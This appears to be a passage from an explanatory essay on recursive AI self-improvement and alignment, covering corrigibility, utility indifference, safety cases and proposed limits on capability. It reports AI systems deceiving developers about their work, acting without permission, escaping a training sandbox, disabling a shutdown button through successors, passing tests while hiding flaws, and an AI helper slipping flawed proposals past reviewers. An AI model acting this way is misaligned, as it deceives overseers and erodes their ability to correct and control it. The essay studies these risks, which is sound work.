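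Roesner and Kohno tested whether something similar could happen to AI coding agents that rewrite their own instructions and tools. They gave three of these agents misleading tests to improve on. In the successful attacks, the agent adopted an unsafe instruction, and its successors inherited it and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks. The instruction often remained when the agents continued to improve on clean tests.

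Whether the attack worked depended on the model, the kind of flaw and how the agent improved itself. One of the three agents became vulnerable only after the researchers changed part of it. The agents didn't need a motive to keep the instruction, like the one Omohundro's chess robot has to keep its goal. A process that selects for high scores won't necessarily remove a fault that doesn't lower them.

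For the same reason, a later gate with good tests can't be relied on to catch faults that an earlier gate with bad tests let through. The new tests have to target the fault, or someone has to return to a version from before it appeared. Thompson's example shows why a clean copy of the code may not be enough if the tool that rebuilds the system is also compromised.

### How short the observed chains are

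*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* collects studies of how safety, goals and fairness change as systems are updated, but few of them follow a system through many updates. In one study, a single round of training on harmless data made two language models more likely to comply with harmful requests. In another, an AI that used the web kept memories of its work over 106 steps. Memories of completed tasks made it more likely to take unsafe actions, while memories of refusals made it safer but led it to refuse legitimate requests.

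Studies of repeated training on a model's own output cover only slightly longer chains of updates. A language model that wrote news became more politically biased over three updates. In a face classifier, differences in accuracy between racial and age groups grew over ten generations. One fairness study covered 500 rounds, but it simulated two groups of users and didn't involve an AI that improved itself.

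These studies' units aren't comparable, because a step by a web agent changes much less than a new round of training. Most of the systems also kept the same improvement method throughout. For the systems that revise their method and then use the revised version, the survey finds more evidence about whether their abilities improve than about whether they stay within their constraints.

Chains of this length can reveal that a kind of drift exists, but they can't show that it is rare enough to ignore. Suppose somebody established that an AI's target survived a hundred updates. If each update carries the same independent risk of losing the target, we could be 95 per cent confident only that this risk is below about 3 per cent. At 3 per cent, half of all such systems would lose their target within 23 updates. Researchers have also measured only behaviour so far, and they can only infer the target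 from it.

### How far self-improvement has gone

Whether these gaps matter soon depends on how much AI systems already improve themselves. The survey counts a system as recursively self-improving only if it revises its method of making improvements and then uses the new method. A coding agent that learns to run tests before submitting its work has improved, but not recursively. It would meet the definition if it also changed how it searches for such lessons and used the new search method in later rounds.

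Some research systems rewrite themselves on a small scale. The Self-Improving Coding Agent edited its own code 15 times, and its success rate on 50 software problems rose from 17 per cent to a peak of 53 per cent. Revised versions of the agent wrote the later edits, but the rule for choosing which version to continue from stayed fixed. Hyperagents can also rewrite the part of itself that proposes improvements. Its developers compared it with a version in which that part couldn't change, which gives better evidence that the recursion helps. Another system retrained its underlying model and used the new model to guide further improvement, but only for two cycles.

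Roesner and Kohno report that Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, now writes a substantial part of its own later versions, with people reviewing the code. This is recursive self-improvement in a loose sense, because each version helps build the next, but it is still far from an AI that rewrites itself without supervision. Writing code is only part of AI research, which also includes deciding what to try and judging whether it worked.

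As long as people review each change, developers can use the weaker standard of gathering new evidence about every version. They can return to an earlier version, repair a faulty test, or pause to investigate. But if AI systems propose changes faster than people can read them, developers will have to slow down or let automated checks decide on more of them. The number of updates that pass without a person understanding them is therefore a better measure of urgency than the share of code that AI writes.

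## Weaker requirements that have been proposed instead

Yudkowsky's standard requires developers to know before launch that every version of an AI will be safe. Developers who gather new evidence about each version are already working to a lower standard. People have argued for lower standards since at least 2012. Each proposal drops or weakens part of the original requirement but still depends on knowing something about the AI's target.

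### Layers of imperfect safeguards

Around 2012, critics on the discussion site LessWrong argued that the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, should not put all its effort into a formal theory of Friendliness. Other groups might build the first human-level AI from rules of thumb, and they would need safeguards that were ready to use. The critics suggested confining the AI, stopping it automatically when it did something suspicious, and giving it more cautious goals. Any of these might fail, but the AI would have to get past all of them.

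Suppose a team has three safeguards, and each stops 90 per cent of dangerous actions. If they fail independently, one dangerous action in a thousand gets past all three, but if the same weakness defeats all of them, one in ten does. One participant in the debate thought that an AI smarter than its designers would almost certainly find such a weakness. A critic replied that this credited the AI with magical powers, and that extra layers would still add some safety.

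Yudkowsky replied that he was asking only for a design that avoids a separate risk of failure at each rewrite, not for perfection. He also thought a low standard stops people from noticing that a design is hopeless. A team satisfied with what it believes is a 40 per cent chance of success won't examine its design closely enough to discover that the real chance is about zero. He advised researchers to choose one part of the problem and look for a solution they could know was right.

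This is good advice for research, but it doesn't show that every design below the standard will fail. Yudkowsky based that claim on his own analysis, and one reader asked whether he had published the analysis.

The disagreement was mostly about speed. The critics accepted that improvised safeguards would be useless against an AI that improved itself very quickly. But they thought there might be a slower period first, when people could use such safeguards to control powerful AIs while somebody finished a trustworthy one. During that period, people would need to know what an AI could do but not much about its goals. Once an AI could defeat the safeguards, safety would again depend on its goals.

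### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI lost confidence that anyone would meet its standard in time, but it never adopted the critics' lower one. In 2024 it made public communication and policy its main priority, while still supporting some technical research. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* explains that the organisation had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop the development of the most capable ("frontier") AI systems for a very long time. In December, MIRI (2024) wrote that an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments suspended this development.

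Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the same case to the public in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international halt. They argued that developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them, so nobody chooses the goals a system ends up with.

MIRI had not proved that a Friendly AI is impossible. Its new strategy relies on a forecast that AI will become dangerous before anyone knows how to make it safe, and that forecast could be wrong about how fast either kind of research will go. The critics of 2012 also thought a full theory might come too late, but they wanted safeguards that were easier to develop, while MIRI came to want everyone to stop building AI.

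### Corrigibility

Yudkowsky accepted automatic alarms as a fallback. They might warn a team early enough that its whole approach was failing, although he expected careless teams to fix the visible fault and carry on. But an AI that can rewrite itself will keep an alarm only if its goals give it reason to let people stop and examine it. He called this a hard open problem.

Research on corrigibility tries to solve it. A corrigible AI lets its operators correct, change or shut it down, so its designers don't need to know that its target is friendly from the start. They need to know that it will let them fix the target. In their 2015 paper *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong asked for an AI that

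- tolerates its programmers' attempts to correct it or shut it down, and preferably helps with them;
- doesn't deceive or manipulate them;
- repairs its safety measures if they break, or at least reports the fault;
- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it when it rewrites itself or builds other systems.

The last condition is needed because an AI could obey its own off switch and still build an assistant that has none. Corrigibility therefore still requires an invariant, but the property every successor must inherit is "accepts correction" rather than "aims at what is good".

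The paper concentrated on the shutdown button. Suppose a factory robot gets one point for each tool it makes and expects to make 100. If it gets only 1 point for shutting down when the button is pressed, it has a reason to disable the button. If it gets 1,000 points, it has a reason to trick somebody into pressing it.

Armstrong's proposal, utility indifference, is to make the two outcomes equally attractive. The robot uses its normal utility function, *U*ₙ, if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, it uses a function *U*ₛ that rewards shutting down, plus a compensation *c*:

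*c* = E[*U*ₙ | no press] − E[*U*ₛ | press]

Here *c* is 100 − 1, or 99. The robot now expects 100 points whether or not anyone presses the button, so it has no reason to prevent or cause a press. After a press, *c* is fixed and shutting down still earns an extra point, so the robot shuts down.

This fails when the robot builds a successor. Suppose a successor without the circuit that detects the button press would use slightly less metal, leaving enough for one more tool. If nobody presses the button, the plan yields 101 points. If somebody does, the successor ignores it and *U*ₛ gives 0, but the robot calculates the compensation separately for each plan, so *c* is 101 for this one. The plan is worth 101 points either way, so the robot chooses it over keeping the circuit.

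The compensation makes the robot plan as if nobody will ever press the button. It therefore has no reason to stop people from pressing the button, but also no reason to keep the button working, and it would dismantle the button if it could use the parts. The designers could add a rule that all successors must obey the button, but they would need a definition of "successor" that covers every machine the robot might build, hire or influence. The 2015 paper concluded that no proposal it had examined met all the conditions, even for this simple case.

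In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, Jeremy Gillen describes Yudkowsky's original hope as an AI that understands that it may be flawed and keeps understanding this as it learns. Gillen compares the difficulty to that of someone who follows moral rules only because they usually have the best results, and so has a reason to break a rule whenever he is sure that would be better. The AI has to become confident about many things to be useful, but must never become so confident in its own judgement that it stops deferring. Gillen thinks this is easy to arrange in a toy model but would be an impressive achievement in a realistic system.

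Max Harms, another alignment researcher, would make corrigibility the AI's only goal. In his version, the AI aims to empower a particular person or group without manipulating them. The AI then has no separate goal, such as making tools, that correction could interfere with. But as Gillen points out, when the AI and its operators design the next version together, the AI may have an incentive to let them make certain mistakes. Only its aversion to manipulation prevents this, so that aversion would have to be very reliable.

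Designers who relied on corrigibility would still have to know that the AI's target includes accepting correction at every level of ability. This is a much narrower requirement than knowing that the target is good for humanity, and they could partly test it by pressing the shutdown button. But an AI that aimed to avoid correction later would also have a reason to shut down during a test. Even perfect corrigibility would leave the outcome dependent on the people giving the orders.

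### Errors that shrink

The original requirement allows no drift, because a slightly wrong target could stay wrong forever or get worse. Paul Christiano argued that a corrigible AI could correct such errors. *Corrigibility* (Christiano, 2017), a post with the same title as the earlier paper, compares the usual view of alignment to walking along a balance beam, where any slip is fatal. Christiano thought a corrigible AI would be more like someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, where the sides guide him back.

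An AI that prefers successors with its own preferences passes on any errors in those preferences. A corrigible AI instead prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences. Even if it has only a rough idea of what the overseer prefers, it can tell that the overseer would like the next version to have a better idea. AIs that start close enough to reason this way would all move towards the same acceptable result. Christiano called this range of starting points a basin of attraction.

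Christiano had in mind an AI that acts on what its overseer currently wants, including the overseer's wish to stay in control. It would switch off because the overseer wanted it to, with no need to balance two utility functions. He contrasted it with an AI that has approximately the overseer's long-term values and accepts correction only because doing so serves those values. A small difference in values could turn that AI into an adversary.

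A simple model gives the condition for errors to shrink. Let *e* be how far the current version is from what its overseer wants. Each update leaves a fraction *r* of the old error and adds new mistakes of size *m*, so the next version has an error of

*re* + *m*

If *r* is 0.5 and *m* is 1, an AI that starts with an error of 8 has successors with errors of 5, 3.5 and 2.75, and the error approaches *m*/(1 − *r*), which is 2. If *r* is 1.1, the errors go from 8 to 9.8 to 11.8 and keep growing.

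The basin also has an edge, where the AI stops wanting correction. If the edge is at an error of 10, the second series has already crossed it. Even when *r* is 0.5 and the error has settled at 2, one new mistake of more than 9 would push the AI past the edge. Errors must therefore shrink on average, and no single mistake can be large enough to push the AI past the edge. If each update carries an independent risk of such a mistake, the chain will eventually fail.

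Christiano knew his picture was a simplification. He wrote that some "small" changes to a mind would surely push it out of the ravine, and that designers have to build AIs whose likely successors all stay inside. One reader compared the situation to a space probe that people can reprogram by radio. They can change nearly anything about it, including the language it accepts, but if they accidentally send instructions that break the receiver, they can't send any more.

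Errors don't always shrink. In the earlier example of an agent that chooses actions slightly worse than the best, *r* would be about 1.01. But Tětek and colleagues' model excludes outside correction, which Christiano was relying on.

Gillen objects that the process of correction will run out of visible problems. He compares it to building a new type of cargo ship that must survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear but can be tested only on a lake. The builders will quickly fix the leaks and the poor steering. After that, tests on the lake won't show whether the hull can take the stress of ocean waves, so the builders need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake.

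An AI's good behaviour might fail only after it has helped with ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own motives. Suppose it behaves well by asking what an imagined overseer would say, but only on subjects where it thinks the overseer knows more than it does. It would pass every early test. As it learned more, it would consult the overseer less and less, until he had no influence at all. The AI and its developers might both miss this flaw in advance. If the developers did notice bad behaviour and trained against it, the AI might only learn to pass the test.

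In the simple model, this means people can reduce only the error they can detect. The measured error could fall with every update while the undetected error stayed the same or grew. Gillen accepts that better tools for reading a model's internals would help a little, but thinks the improvement would soon level off. He concludes that this route is nearly certain to fail. He reached this estimate by imagining possible designs and counting the hidden flaws each might have, a method he admits could exaggerate the risk.

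Christiano expected prediction to become easier as AIs improved. An AI doesn't need a detailed model of someone to predict that he doesn't want to be lied to, and judging whether a plan would mislead him should be easier than inventing the plan. This is plausible, but the developers would also have to know that the AI acts on its predictions. Yudkowsky also worried that an AI might reinterpret the principle of corrigibility when it became smarter, so he wanted a version simple enough for people to formalise and check. Christiano doubted that the AI would treat corrigibility as a principle to reconsider, because he expected it to be part of how the AI reasoned.

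He wrote that people could already write code that was "reasonably likely to solve the problem (though not knowably)". This would leave designers in the same position as the team that builds a friendly AI by luck. To do better, they would have to know that the first version lies inside the basin and that *r* stays below 1 as the AI becomes more capable. Nobody has measured *r* or shown where the basin's edge is.

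### A new safety case for each model

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. If developers write a new one for every model, they don't have to know everything before the first launch, only enough to justify the next step.

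In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, as well as before release. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepted that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

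The guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring, but not the use of models after training. According to the Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, they advise developers to avoid rewarding cheating, to check whether models recognise when they are being tested, and to keep tamper-proof records of what AI agents do. They also advise against showing automated graders a model's step-by-step reasoning, because the model might learn to write reasoning that pleases the graders.

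*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (IT之家, 2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, reports OpenAI's proposal that several senior managers should review each safety case and that any of them should be able to veto the training run. Developers should also be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model's output, for example as training data or as grades for another model. Such tracing addresses inherited faults, since a model that writes its successor's training data can pass on its errors.

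Review has already stopped one successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release OpenAI cancelled in September 2026 after internal tests. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Developers can therefore notice when a new version is worse than the last, at least if its faults are visible. A version that hid the same faults better might have looked like an improvement.

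A safety case can argue that a model is unable to cause a disaster or that it wouldn't try to. Arguing that it is unable to requires hardly any knowledge of the model's goals. OpenAI relies on this argument most during training. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it trains its frontier models in sandboxes, which are isolated environments without live internet access. OpenAI has its strongest models try to break out of these sandboxes so that people can find the gaps.

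The precaution followed real failures. IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that on 20 September a model in training got limited internet access through a misconfigured part of the network. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It also built a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

The argument that a model is safe because it is unable to cause harm gets weaker as models become more capable, and OpenAI relies more on alignment when it gives models wider access. At some point, a safety case has to depend mainly on what the model is trying to do. Developers then need the same evidence about the model's goals that the original requirement calls for, but only for the current model. Alignment audits are the most direct source of this evidence, but they still miss many goals that researchers have planted.

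Mowshowitz thought OpenAI's list would be a large improvement if the company carried it out in full, but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worried about the habit of listing known risks, since a list leaves out whatever nobody has thought of. He also wanted any attempt to misbehave to count as an incident, even if a safeguard blocked it or the model gave up for strategic reasons. This is a sensible addition because a blocked attempt is good evidence about the target, while the lack of harm is evidence only about the safeguard.

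### AI systems that do alignment research

People may not be able to produce good enough safety cases by themselves as models become harder to understand. In 2023 OpenAI announced a plan to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and use it to align more powerful systems. It disbanded the team responsible the following year, but the general idea still has supporters. Carlsmith, for example, thinks the first safe superintelligent systems should help people make the next ones safe.

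The plan requires people to trust one helper at a time instead of knowing about every version in advance. It is appealing because checking an idea is often easier than coming up with it. This is true of formal proofs, but most alignment research consists of experiments and arguments about what the experiments mean, and a clever researcher can make these misleading.

Suppose a helper makes 100 proposals, 50 of which have a hidden flaw, and human reviewers accept all the sound ones and catch 45 of the 50 flawed ones. Of the 55 proposals they accept, 5 are flawed. Now suppose the helper wants its flawed proposals to pass and knows which kinds of flaw the reviewers overlook. It could give all 50 that kind of flaw, and the reviewers would then accept all 100 proposals, half of them flawed. The reviewers are equally skilled in both cases, and only the helper's goal differs.

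An honest helper may not be enough either. Gillen argues that an AI, much like its developers, has to speculate about how it will change after years of learning. Telling the truth about every flaw it has noticed doesn't reveal the others. He thinks that to solve the problem, the AI would have to invent a way of building AI that engineers can understand, instead of making small adjustments to current methods.

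This is a strong objection to relying on the helper's reports about itself, but a weaker one to using it for research. An AI that does years of theoretical work in a month might find the theory that people lack. The developers would need to know that it isn't trying to mislead them and that it is competent at judging alignment research, where mistakes can go unnoticed for a long time. They wouldn't need to know that it would be safe with unlimited power, as long as it stayed too weak to escape while it did the work. But an AI that can solve a problem that has defeated human researchers may also be able to escape.

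### Limits on self-improvement

If AIs don't rewrite themselves, nobody has to show that their goals survive rewriting. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement was not yet happening, and that developers should not pursue it "unless and until it can be done safely", as Business Today reported in *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

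Later proposals would limit how capable AI becomes by any route. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for common limits that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He expected AI to help make fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027 that could outpace progress on safety, according to *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (International Business Times, 2026).

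Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. According to *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (Anews, 2026), the limits could rise as safeguards improved and people became more capable. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each threshold. The first would depend on whether they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

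Pachocki suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ to the *n* tokens that actually come next, its perplexity is

exp( −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n* )

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. If the probability is one in two, its perplexity is 2, so lower is better.

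Perplexity is a single number that developers can calculate early in training, but it is a doubtful basis for a safety limit. InfoCom (2026), a Greek news site, in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*, reports that Pachocki himself accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, which come from its internal code. A developer could stay within the limit and still make a model much more capable by letting it reason for longer or giving it better tools. Perplexity also doesn't indicate what a model is aiming for.

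Pachocki's proposal also leaves open what the safety milestone would be, how anyone would measure it and who would verify it. He gave one example, a successor to the current method of monitoring a model's step-by-step reasoning.

Opponents of limits and pauses argue that a developer that stops may let a less careful one take the lead. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage from its own September pause as a reason for common standards, but those would have to include rivals who may prefer to keep going and governments that see AI as a matter of national security. Opponents also argue that delay postpones the benefits of AI, such as new medicines, and that rules only a few large companies can satisfy might concentrate power in those companies.

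A pause could also make later progress more sudden. If the computing power available for a training run doubles every year and everyone stops training for four years, the first run afterwards could use sixteen times as much as the last run before the pause. Governments could prevent this by restricting chips as well as training, but that would require a much stricter agreement. Some researchers add that they need frontier models to study the safety of frontier models.

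These are good reasons to doubt that a unilateral or badly designed pause would help, but they don't make self-rewriting any safer. Short pauses are possible. In August 2026, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. *I Love Technology but I Love People More*, in Republic World, reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment. Competitors have never tried to keep up a pause for years, so it is unclear whether they could.

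A ban on self-improvement would also need to define clearly what counts as self-improvement. AI systems already write much of the code for their successors, and people approve it. If that approval becomes a formality, the systems are effectively rewriting themselves. The ban would also have to cover any new machines that an AI builds.

Even a fully effective ban on self-modification would leave the rest of the requirement in place, because an AI that never changes its own code can still be smarter than its designers and have a bad goal. Altman and Brockman warned that people might lose control even of an aligned system if its abilities went far beyond their understanding. If an AI's abilities were limited enough, people could rely on containment while knowing very little about its goal. Nobody has established how low that limit must be, and measuring how well a model predicts text can't determine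 it.
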